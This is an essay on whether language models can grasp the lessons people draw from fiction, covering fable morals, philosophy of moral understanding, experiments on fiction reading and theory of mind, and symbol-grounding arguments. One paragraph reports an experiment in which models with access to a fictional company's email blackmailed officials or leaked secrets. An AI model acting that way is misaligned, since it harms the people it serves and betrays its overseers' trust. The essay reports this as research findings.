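# Can language models trained on text grasp the lessons people draw from fiction?

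## What would count as grasping the lesson of a story?

People often say that novels, fables and plays have taught them how to behave, how other people think, or what a feeling is like. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly existing writing, including many stories and much of what people have written about them. Whether it can grasp the lessons readers take from fiction depends partly on the system and partly on what "grasp" means. The word covers several abilities that usually occur together in people but can be distinguished using one short fable.

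A wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to any animal that removes it. A crane finally believes him, reaches in with her long beak and pulls out the bone. When she asks for her reward, the wolf tells her that she has already had it, because she put her head in a wolf's mouth and got it out safely.

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) uses "The Wolf and the Crane," a story traditionally credited to Aesop, as the sample item of a multiple-choice test on fables. The moral marked correct is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

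### Four tests

A reader might show that they grasp this fable by stating its moral, defending that moral against a plausible rival, applying it to a case with no animals in it, or feeling or acting differently after reading it. These four categories were made up for this question and are not an established scheme. Philosophers who write about moral understanding use different ones.

Stating the moral is the easiest of the four. Many editions print the moral under the fable, so a child who has memorised the page can recite it without following the plot.

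Defending the usual moral about serving the wicked takes more than reciting it, because the fable supports other morals too. In *The Fables of Phædrus*, a Roman collection of the first century, Phædrus finds two mistakes in the crane's conduct: she helped someone who did not deserve it, and she went where she could not be sure of getting away. The modern moral leaves out the danger and is only about reward. Joseph Jacobs's 1894 version, available from Project Gutenberg, ends with "Gratitude and greed go not together", without specifying whose greed. The Library of Congress's *The Wolf & the Crane* describes the crane herself as "grasping in nature", so a reader could take the story to be about her, though that version keeps the moral about serving the wicked. The best defence of the usual moral is probably counterfactual. If the crane were not greedy, the wolf would still cheat her, but if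 the wolf were not wicked, there would be no story. Making this argument requires using the plot in a way that reciting a memorised moral does not.

Suppose a bookkeeper agrees to straighten out the accounts of a firm notorious for cheating its suppliers, in return for a large fee. After the audit, the owner refuses to pay and tells her she is lucky he kept her name out of it. The fable fits, though the two stories share almost no words. Now suppose instead that her client is honest and means to pay her, but goes bankrupt. She loses her fee again, but the lesson doesn't apply, because it was about whom one serves. Applying a moral includes recognizing the cases it doesn't cover. An application can also change the moral. Early in the reign of the Roman emperor Hadrian, Joshua ben Hananiah used a version of the fable to dissuade the Jews from rebelling against Rome and putting their heads back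 into the wolf's jaws. His application is brilliant, but it is closer to the wolf's sneer than to the moral stated under the fable.

A reader changed by the fable might feel indignant on the crane's behalf, or be more cautious the next time a bully needs a favour. This test needs a comparison, because if a reader was already wary of bullies, their wariness afterwards doesn't show that the fable had any effect.

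### Why a pass on one test does not carry over

The closest philosophical account is Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. According to the summary in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (Routley, 2024), a person who understands a moral claim can explain why it holds, follow someone else's explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in relevantly similar cases. These are abilities to defend and apply a lesson. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa, 2017) objects that the list is too narrow because it cannot account for what a person learns by living through something.

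An examiner can usually tell whether a person understands a concept from a good definition or a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings that people actually have. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept and $f^*$ the correct interpretation. A minimal set of examples $S$ is a "keystone" if any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A perfect score on a keystone therefore shows that a person understands the concept, but a language model that can go wrong in ways no person does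 may get the same score and still have the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example to specification, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When they only had to say whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong.

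Those models are well behind the ones of late 2026, and newer results are mixed. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study set in the game Minecraft, finds that the gap in applying knowledge is "rapidly shrinking for frontier models". Its agents also did better when their notes recorded the conditions under which a claim holds, which supports the point made by the example of the bankrupt client. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising a character's state of mind with using it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on use. On another, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points in favour of recognition to a slight advantage for use, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on use than on recognition. The gap therefore varies across language models and tasks,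 and its size on one task is a poor guide to its size on another.

A model can also act competently without first stating what it will do. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has models write a plan before they run simulated laboratory experiments. Decisions the plan stated in full earned 87% of their maximum score, but decisions the plan never mentioned still earned 62%. Anyone who graded only the plans would have misjudged many of the decisions.

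Someone can defend a moral without living by it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who means to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. He can explain exactly why this would be wrong, but he does not count its wrongness as a reason against doing it. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he ought not to do it but gives in to the temptation of the money. Unlike the second manager, the first has not got from "this is wrong" to "I should not do this", so he lacks a piece of understanding as well as a motive. The comparison seems right, and it means that conduct alone is a poor test of whether someone has grasped a moral, because the two managers behave alike even though only the first has failed to understand.

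Language models show a similar split between judging and acting. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes how a model can call an act wrong as an observer and then commit it as the agent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's email and then put the models' goals in conflict. Some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, although they score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment.

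Good conduct needs the same scrutiny. In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents make deliveries as part of a team and must give something up to spare an animal. They killed far fewer animals when their instructions listed moral conduct as one of the things to be scored. The relevant idea was available to the models all along, but whether they acted on it depended on the instructions. To find out whether a fable has changed a model, a researcher must therefore compare its conduct with and without the fable, and should not tell it that its morals are being tested.

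### Story morals and looser lessons

A lesson, broadly, is anything a reader takes from a story and can use outside it. A story moral is narrower. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) defines it as a short, often memorable statement of a central lesson or insight of the story. Fables suit such statements. The fables that Marcuzzo and colleagues collected average 133 words, and their morals average just under 12. But Wu and Piper point out that "The Ant and the Grasshopper" can teach one reader that hard work is rewarded and another that those who have should share.

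One-line morals seem even less stable for novels, judging by the human half of Wu and Piper's study. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and collected three morals for each combination, 588 in all. They then scored pairs of morals for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the highest possible score. Pairs from readers of different languages averaged 0.42. Pairs from readers of the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

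These people had read summaries of a few hundred words. A summary may leave out much of what a novel teaches. A reader of Jane Austen's *Emma* can report that one should not meddle in other people's courtships, which is true but can be learned without a novel. The reader also sees Mr Elton's behaviour largely through Emma's eyes for many chapters, and may share her mistaken confidence that he is courting her friend. Discovering how sound that wrong reading felt is also a lesson, and there is no obvious way to state it in one line.

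Dishaw describes a journalist, Anna, who must decide whether to tell her family about a dangerous trip. She weighs both their worry and the wrongness of lying, but reaches the wrong verdict. Dishaw still credits her with partial understanding because she sees how each consideration bears on what to do. Fiction can teach this kind of weighing without recommending a verdict, in which case a multiple-choice test has no sentence to mark as correct.

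### How a language model is trained

The basic idea is older than neural networks. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace it to Claude Shannon's 1948 work and illustrate it with "Call me Ishmael". Early systems counted how often one word followed another in a collection of text, such as "me" after "Call", and turned the counts into probabilities. A neural network replaces these counts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can give sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its training text.

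During pretraining, the first and largest stage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. For a passage of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the error, or loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

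Suppose the text is "The wolf swallowed a bone". After "The wolf swallowed", the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5, and after "a" it gives "bone" 0.1. The losses on these two words are 0.69 and 2.30, averaging about 1.50. The procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "bone" rises to 0.2, its loss falls to 1.61. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Some models instead learn to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The best known is Google's BERT, from 2018. The first GPT learned from about seven thousand novels, and BERT learned from the same novels plus English-language Wikipedia.

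The formula doesn't mention morals, but when a fable about a wolf ends "Expect no reward for serving the", the loss falls if the network makes "wicked" likely. The network can do that by memorizing the sentence or by keeping track of how the wolf behaved. The loss is the same either way, so a correct moral alone is little evidence of how a model arrived at it.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. If raters like tactful, uplifting morals, the model will tend to produce them, whatever the fable. Training in stages may also affect the gap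 between a model's judgment and its conduct. In the models that *Principled Under Pressure* examines, a broad representation of morality forms during pretraining, while the decision to refuse a request develops later and draws on only a narrow part of it.

### Meeting a story in training and reading it in a prompt

A model can encounter "The Wolf and the Crane" in training or in a prompt. In training, the fable, like everything else in the data, makes a small change spread across the model's parameters, and no one can simply read the text back from that change. A famous fable appears many times in the data, usually with its moral and often with commentary. In a prompt, the fable is part of the input. The parameters don't change, and the model can use the exact words while it writes its answer. Roland and So note that current models can use millions of words at once, enough for a long novel.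 The model loses access to the fable when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves notes or the developer later trains on the exchange.

When a model in an experiment gives the moral of an old fable, it is hard to tell whether it worked the moral out from the text or recalled it from training. Marcuzzo and colleagues assume that models have already been trained on most of what is on the internet. Using a newly written story removes much of that doubt. "Coming away changed" can also mean two things for a model. A story in the prompt can alter its behavior for the rest of a conversation, while training on stories can alter its behavior everywhere. To study the effect of training, researchers have to train models with and without stories.

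"Trained on recorded text" still fairly describes how most language models of late 2026 begin, but many also learn from images, and some from sound or video. These are records too, though a picture of a crane carries information that the word does not. Feedback on actions differs more from recorded text. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets a score is learning from something that did not exist until it acted. Such practice probably teaches more about debugging than about ingratitude. Written language remains the most likely main source for learning what a promise is, or why the wolf's reply is an insult. Outsiders can rarely check, since developers publish little about the mix of training data, and Roland and So call the contents of training data notoriously difficult to establish.

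## What do people learn from fiction?

Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether people learn anything worth knowing from stories. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how reading fiction affects people, but these mostly measure something much narrower than what the philosophers are arguing about.

### Nussbaum on the particular case

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, makes the best-known modern case for learning from novels in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She starts from Aristotle's view that general rules can't determine what to do in a particular situation, because every situation has features that no rule covers. Someone who believes in keeping promises may still have to decide which of two promises to break, and how to break it kindly. To decide, they have to notice what matters in that case, an ability Nussbaum calls perception. She thinks novels are good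 practice for it. Henry James describes a few people at such length that the reader learns things about them that no rule covers, and the reader has nothing to gain or lose by judging them fairly.

Greg Currie's *Cracks in the glass* discusses in detail one of Nussbaum's examples, from James's *The Golden Bowl*. Adam Verver has to let his grown-up daughter Maggie go her own way. He manages it when he pictures her as a sea creature floating at ease in warm, bright water. Nussbaum counts this picture as a moral achievement in itself, as well as a cause of what Adam then says and does. He could have followed a rule about respecting a daughter's independence and stepped back while still resenting her.

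Currie asks whether anyone needs to read *The Golden Bowl* to recognise that loved ones are not interchangeable. This objection is a little unfair to Nussbaum, who mainly claims that readers acquire a skill, but it is a serious one for anyone who thinks that readers learn new truths from novels.

### Stolnitz and *Pride and Prejudice*

The philosopher Jerome Stolnitz pressed that objection in a 1992 article, "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art". He begins by arguing that scientists have methods and historians have documents, but nobody has a method for arriving at artistic truth. He adds that people speak of artistic truth but hardly ever of artistic knowledge, and that no one has heard of "artistic believers", although there are religious believers and people who believe or distrust the findings of science.

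He then tries to state the truth in a novel. For *Pride and Prejudice*, he offers "stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart", which Page quotes in *Literary Appreciation and the Reconfiguration of Understanding* as the most famous attack of its kind. If the lesson is only about Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy, it concerns two people who never existed. If it is about people in general, it is a commonplace, and it is unclear how many people it covers. It would be false if it meant "always" and too trivial to justify a novel if it meant "sometimes". An encyclopedia entry, *Art, Truth in*, adds that a reader probably needs to know the commonplace already to follow the plot, in which case she can't have learned it from the novel.

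Stolnitz's sentence is a poor summary of the novel. Elizabeth and Darcy marry, so pride and prejudice don't keep them apart for long, and the sentence omits how Elizabeth goes wrong. At a ball Darcy says, within her hearing, that she is not handsome enough to tempt him. Then a charming officer, George Wickham, tells her that Darcy cheated him out of a church living, and she believes him at once. When Darcy gives his side in a letter, she realises that she has favoured the man who flattered her and condemned the man who slighted her. A fairer summary would be that people who are proud of their judgement of character may really be judging others by how those others treat them. This is less obvious than Stolnitz's version, but most adults would agree with it before opening the book, so Stolnitz is right that even a good summary of the novel tells readers little that is new.

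His account of what happens to the reader is weaker. Wickham tells his story to a woman he barely knows. He says he has no wish to avoid Darcy, then stays away from the ball where they would have met. Austen states both facts openly, but a first-time reader can easily overlook them because Wickham is agreeable and Darcy is rude. When Elizabeth goes back over the conversation, she wonders how she missed its impropriety. A reader who missed it too has made the mistake that the summary describes. Part of the lesson comes from having shared the error, as with Emma's confidence about Mr Elton.

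Several philosophers defend fiction in roughly this way. *Can Fiction Offer Moral Truth Beyond Truisms?* says the moral truth lies in what readers do with their imagination and feelings as they read. Vidmar, in *Truths and Trivialities of Literature*, argues that readers can benefit even from content they already know. Noël Carroll thinks that fiction mainly helps people apply what they know to new and complicated cases. Currie answers that a person who connects two old beliefs has acquired a new one, so Carroll is still claiming that fiction provides new knowledge. Currie seems right, but his objection doesn't weaken Carroll's defense much, since the reader might not have reached the new belief alone.

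There are limits to the defence that fiction teaches through the experience of reading. A reader who already knows the plot of *Pride and Prejudice* from a film won't be fooled by Wickham, and one who is fooled may be no quicker to spot the next charming liar. If the lesson lies in the experience, analysing the novel can't settle whether people learn it, because that depends on how reading affects them.

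### Two lessons from one fable

Stolnitz also writes as if each work had one truth to extract. In the usual version of "The Ant and the Grasshopper", a grasshopper sings all summer while an ant stores grain. When winter comes, the grasshopper begs for food, and the ant tells her to dance. Readers agree about what happened but draw different morals. Some judge the grasshopper and conclude that people should work hard, while others judge the ant and conclude that people should share.

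People have long disagreed about the lesson of the ant and the grasshopper. Jean de La Fontaine's French version of 1668 ends without a moral, and its one comment on the ant, that she is no lender, is ironic enough to suit either side. Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained in *Émile* (1762) that children would identify with the ant and learn from her to refuse a beggar and mock him. In another fable in the Aesopic tradition, the ant was once a farmer who stole his neighbours' crops, and he kept taking other people's grain after Zeus transformed him. In Somerset Maugham's short story "The Ant and the Grasshopper", an idle man gets engaged to a rich woman old enough to be his mother. She dies and leaves him her fortune, which infuriates his hard-working brother.

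Most tellings of the fable leave open whether the ant has grain to spare and whether the grasshopper could have stored any. Readers have to fill these gaps from their own convictions, and their culture may influence how they do it. The case for sharing is weaker if the ant has barely enough for her own young, and the grasshopper can't be blamed if she was ill all summer. Some readings are still plainly wrong, such as that the ant was lazy. But a reader who prefers the moral about sharing hasn't misunderstood the story, and an examiner who accepted only the moral about work would be testing whether readers shared the examiner's view.

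In *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994), Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen argue that the literary value of a work depends on how it develops its themes, and that the truth of any general statement about those themes adds nothing to it. Their evidence is how critics discuss literature. A critic may argue that George Eliot's *Middlemarch* is about high hopes worn down by circumstance, and show how the careers of Dorothea and Lydgate fit that description, but she doesn't then check whether high hopes usually end that way. If such checking were part of appreciating literature, critics would argue about whether these general statements are true, and on the whole they don't.

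Critics do sometimes praise writers for getting people right, and Currie's paper gives two examples that are awkward for Lamarque and Olsen's view. F. R. Leavis wrote of *Hard Times* that Dickens did not misrepresent human nature, and Samuel Johnson praised Shakespeare for showing how people would behave in trials they will never face. Currie replies that neither man was in a position to know. His reply supports a weaker form of Lamarque and Olsen's view, since critics who make these claims rarely check them. Lamarque and Olsen don't deny that people can learn from literature, only that learning is what makes it good, so a reader could agree with them and still learn a great deal from *Middlemarch*.

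### Currie's doubts

Currie mainly worries that what readers take for insight may be false. He imagines someone who wants to ski like a champion. A slowed-down film of a champion would help, because it records what the skier did. A cartoon would help only if the animator already knew how champions ski. Currie thinks novelists are in the animator's position, and probably often get the subtlest workings of the mind wrong. He grants that our everyday understanding of other people is good enough for most purposes, and that simple moral tales may help children, so his argument mostly doesn't apply to fables.

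Currie sets two conditions for learning from fiction. Under "fidelity", the characters must think, feel and act within the limits of what real people can do. Under "enhancement", the fiction must let readers engage with those thoughts and feelings in a way that would be hard with real people. *The Golden Bowl* seems to meet the second condition, since readers get closer to Adam Verver's thoughts than to most fathers'. Currie doubts that it meets the first. Nobody has shown that picturing a daughter as a sea creature helps a man treat her well. James's prose makes the idea feel right, and readers may mistake the force of the writing for evidence.

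Currie cites an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues to show how easily false material influences readers. Participants read an account of a crime in which some statements, printed in red, were clearly labelled as false. Those who had to search for digits while they read tended to recommend longer prison terms if the red statements made the crime seem worse. Currie suggests that a difficult literary style may distract readers in a similar way. This is probably the weakest step in his case, because difficult prose draws attention to the text, while a digit search draws attention away from it. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) mentions an opposing theory, that easy texts encourage shallow reading and harder ones make readers more careful. Currie's general worry has better support. The same review cites several experiments in which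 readers picked up false information from fiction even though they knew that authors make things up.

Fiction may still teach people something. In *Art doesn't make us better humans*, Currie accepts that it can provide many kinds of knowledge and denies only that there is evidence that it provides moral knowledge.

### Does a short story help people read other minds?

Kidd and Castano (2013) made this question famous with *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*. They studied people's ability to work out what others think and feel, which is close to Nussbaum's perception but much easier to measure. They predicted that literary fiction would improve this ability more than popular fiction, because literary characters are harder to understand. In the first of five experiments, they randomly assigned 86 people to read one of three literary stories or one of three pieces of nonfiction.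 The second compared literary fiction, popular fiction and no reading in 114 people, and the fifth had 356 participants, according to the summary by CultureCase (2014).

Most of the experiments used a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. It has 36 photographs of actors' eyes, each with four words to choose from, such as "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful". In the fifth experiment, readers of literary fiction averaged 1.25 more correct answers than readers of popular fiction, after adjusting for factors such as age and education.

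*The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind* (van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018) examined how strong these results were. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of text had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If an effect is real, repeated experiments should produce many p-values far below 0.05. Kidd and Castano's four comparisons of literary with popular fiction have p-values of about 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. Values clustered so close to 0.05 are weak evidence, and they can be a sign that researchers have reported results selectively.

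Larger attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. Panero, Weisberg and colleagues combined the work of three research groups, with 792 participants in total, in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (2016) and found no advantage for literary fiction. Samur, Tops and Koole ran four experiments with 1,006 people for *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?* (2018) and also found none. Kidd and Castano objected that Panero's team had kept participants who hadn't read the texts. Van Kuijk and colleagues report that removing those participants restores an advantage over popular fiction, but Panero's team replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* that the original pattern of results still does not reappear.

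Van Kuijk and colleagues found the effect in their own replication, with an advantage of 1.46 right answers among 393 people. When they pooled this with Kidd and Castano's results and the other replications, the advantage fell to 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 1.66. The interval includes zero, so the pooled data are compatible with no effect. Their own result also depended on how they excluded fast readers. They excluded people who averaged less than 30 seconds per page. In an earlier analysis of the same data, some of the same researchers had excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any page, and the effect disappeared. The stricter rule seems better, since a person who skips a page has not read the story.

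The Language Log post *"Literary" vs. "popular" fiction again* makes the simpler criticism that a few texts picked by the experimenters can't represent whole kinds of fiction. Van Kuijk and colleagues' replication supports this. Readers of Alice Munro's "Corrie" averaged 28.23, readers of "The Vandercook", another of the literary stories, averaged 27.18, and readers of a Dashiell Hammett detective story averaged 26.95. The gap between these two literary stories is more than four times the gap between "The Vandercook" and the Hammett story.

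### The combined evidence

Wimmer and colleagues, including Currie, the sceptic about moral learning, carried out the largest meta-analysis on this question. It pools the results of 70 experiments in which researchers assigned some people to read fiction and others to read nonfiction, watch fiction or read nothing. The overall benefit was $g = 0.14$, where $g$ is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 54% of the time. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (2018), an earlier meta-analysis of 14 studies, reported almost the same benefit, 0.15 to 0.16.

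Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.23 compared with reading nothing but only 0.10 compared with reading nonfiction, so some of it may come from reading in general. Published experiments averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.04, which isn't reliably different from zero. The difference between the two averages is not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

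Wimmer and colleagues also pooled 114 studies of how lifetime reading of fiction goes together with various abilities. Many researchers measure lifetime reading by asking people to pick real authors out of a list that includes invented names. Here the measure is a correlation, $r$, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The overall figure was 0.16. The rough conversion $g \approx 2r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ makes the two sets of results comparable:

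| Outcome | Experiments ($g$) | Lifetime reading ($r$) | $r$ converted to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Working out mental states | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| General cognitive abilities | not included | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Verbal abilities | not included | 0.43 | 0.95 |

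Overall, lifetime reading looks more than twice as beneficial as reading in an experiment, but much of the gap comes from verbal and general abilities, which the pooled experiments didn't cover. For empathy and for working out mental states, the two kinds of study give fairly similar results. An earlier meta-analysis by Mumper and Gerrig (2017) found a correlation of 0.21 between fiction reading and skill at working out mental states, equivalent to a $g$ of about 0.43, so the size of the gap depends on which studies one counts.

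A correlation can't show that reading caused the benefit. People with good vocabularies may read more novels, and they also have an advantage on the eyes test, where it helps to know exactly what each of the four words means. Some studies find no correlation at all. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2021) tested 150 students and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking (*Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*).

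The newest meta-analysis, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026), is more favourable. It reports an overall benefit of 0.23, and 0.27 for experiments on theory of mind and the understanding of others' feelings. But it pools only 14 results from 12 studies, and its confidence interval and test statistic for the correlational work are inconsistent with each other. The larger analysis by Wimmer and colleagues is still better evidence.

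### A month of reading

Most experiments don't closely resemble how people normally read. In half of those that Wimmer and colleagues pooled, participants were assigned between 1,500 and 6,000 words, while *Pride and Prejudice* has about 120,000. Someone who does slightly better on a test just after reading a short story may only be in the mood to think about people, and that mood may soon pass.

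Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, studied something closer to ordinary reading. They randomly assigned young adults to read fiction, read nonfiction on subjects such as natural science, or stop reading for pleasure. The two reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or 15 hours in total. The researchers then measured theory of mind, empathy and social functioning, which includes loneliness and social network size. Among the 210 people with complete data, the fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on any of the three. Oddly, the nonfiction readers showed more empathy than the people who had stopped reading for pleasure.

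The study is not decisive. The researchers had planned for 300 participants, and pandemic lockdowns were among the reasons people dropped out. The study could have missed a small benefit or one that takes years to build up. But if reading novels for a month made a large difference to how well people understand each other, a study of this size should probably have found it.

Nussbaum could fairly reply that none of this tests her claim. These studies measure moral cognition by, for instance, having people rate how permissible an action is or recording how quickly they pair moral words with other words. She expects readers of James to notice more in a complicated situation involving particular people. A better test would be to ask readers what each person in an unfamiliar family quarrel had failed to see. Without such results, her account of what novels do for readers remains a plausible hypothesis.

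People can state a fable's lesson, argue about it, and apply it elsewhere, though they often don't notice that a story resembles a new problem until someone points it out. It's reasonable to ask the same of anything else that is said to have grasped a story. It would be unfair to require moral improvement as well, because nobody has reliably shown that reading fiction produces it in people, and many human readers might fail that test too.

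## Can a system that has met only words know what a story means?

A student who had memorised every study guide to *Pride and Prejudice* could answer many questions about the novel without understanding it. Some philosophers and linguists think a language model is always in that position, because it has learned only from text. Philosophers call the link between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about "grounding". The worry that a machine's words lack grounding is older than language models.

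### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The American philosopher John Searle gave the worry its best-known form in 1980, and his main target was a program that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that used stored knowledge of, say, restaurants to fill in what a story left out. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers would say the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's software could give the same answer.

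Searle imagines running the program by hand. He sits in a locked room with a story and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response. With good enough rules, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea the story is about a hamburger. A computer running a program also just matches shapes by rules, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

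Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. This answer mostly repeats the intuition in dispute, since the critics can say that the memorised rules understand something that he doesn't. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera. Searle answered that the camera would only send in more symbols.

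In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question, which he called the symbol grounding problem: how can a machine's symbols be about anything, except to the people who read them? In his example, someone who knows no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and fails, because every definition leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad, unlike Searle, leaves understanding aside and thinks the problem can be solved. Harnad proposed that a learner connects some basic words to things through perception and can then learn other words from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, once told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra they see.

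### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the argument to language models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

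Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B how it works for him. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" on similar occasions, so the octopus sends that. A may be satisfied, though only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

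Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or pixels. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to get across. Understanding is getting from $e$ to $i$. To understand "Open the window!", a listener has to work out what the speaker wants, and that involves a window. The argument then goes like this:

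1. Meaning relates expressions to what speakers want to get across, which is about something outside language.
2. The octopus receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't carry enough information to recover their relation to anything outside language.
4. So the octopus doesn't learn meaning, however well it predicts.

A model that learns only by predicting text receives only forms too, so the same conclusion applies to it.

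When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice. They have trained on a huge amount of writing about bears and sticks, while the octopus has overheard only two people. The bear is therefore no longer a good example of what prediction can't achieve. Bender and Koller can still say that the person running from the bear supplies the meaning of the advice. But then no answer, however good, would count as evidence against their view, and their argument would rest entirely on its premises. Their conclusion also applies only to "language models" in their sense, systems trained only to predict strings, and most assistants now go through other kinds of training too.

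### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning does not depend on a link to things in the world. The word "justice" has a meaning, though it doesn't refer to any thing in the world. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Even "postage stamp" depends less on objects than it seems to. A stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this "conceptual role" view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its connections with payment, letters and delivery, so a system that has those connections has much of the meaning.

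Text contains evidence of these connections because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite experiments on colour words, one of which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe in more detail. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, the numerical codes that computers use for some colours, then asked it for the codes of others. It did well. It had apparently learned from text how colours are arranged, and needed only a few examples to match that arrangement to the real one.

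Piantadosi and Hill concede that reference matters for some concepts, that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, and that models can't try things out and see what happens. They also say that models lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. That was a large gap for a reader of stories, since most plots are about what people want.

Connections between words also cannot settle everything about what the words mean. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, a model would learn the same pattern with the labels exchanged. Nothing in the pattern shows which word belongs to which side of the body. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) prefers a conceptual approach to one based on direct reference, but notes that even theories that explain meaning by inference require some interaction with the world.

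This limit probably matters less for fables. Ingratitude is more like "stamp" than "left", because it is mainly a relation between a favour and the response to it. A system that correctly connects favours, promises and rewards can recognise that the wolf has wronged the crane, even if it couldn't tell a crane from a heron.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires a link to the world and argue that a model's words may inherit that link. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence. He has read only one line about Peano, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's theorem. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

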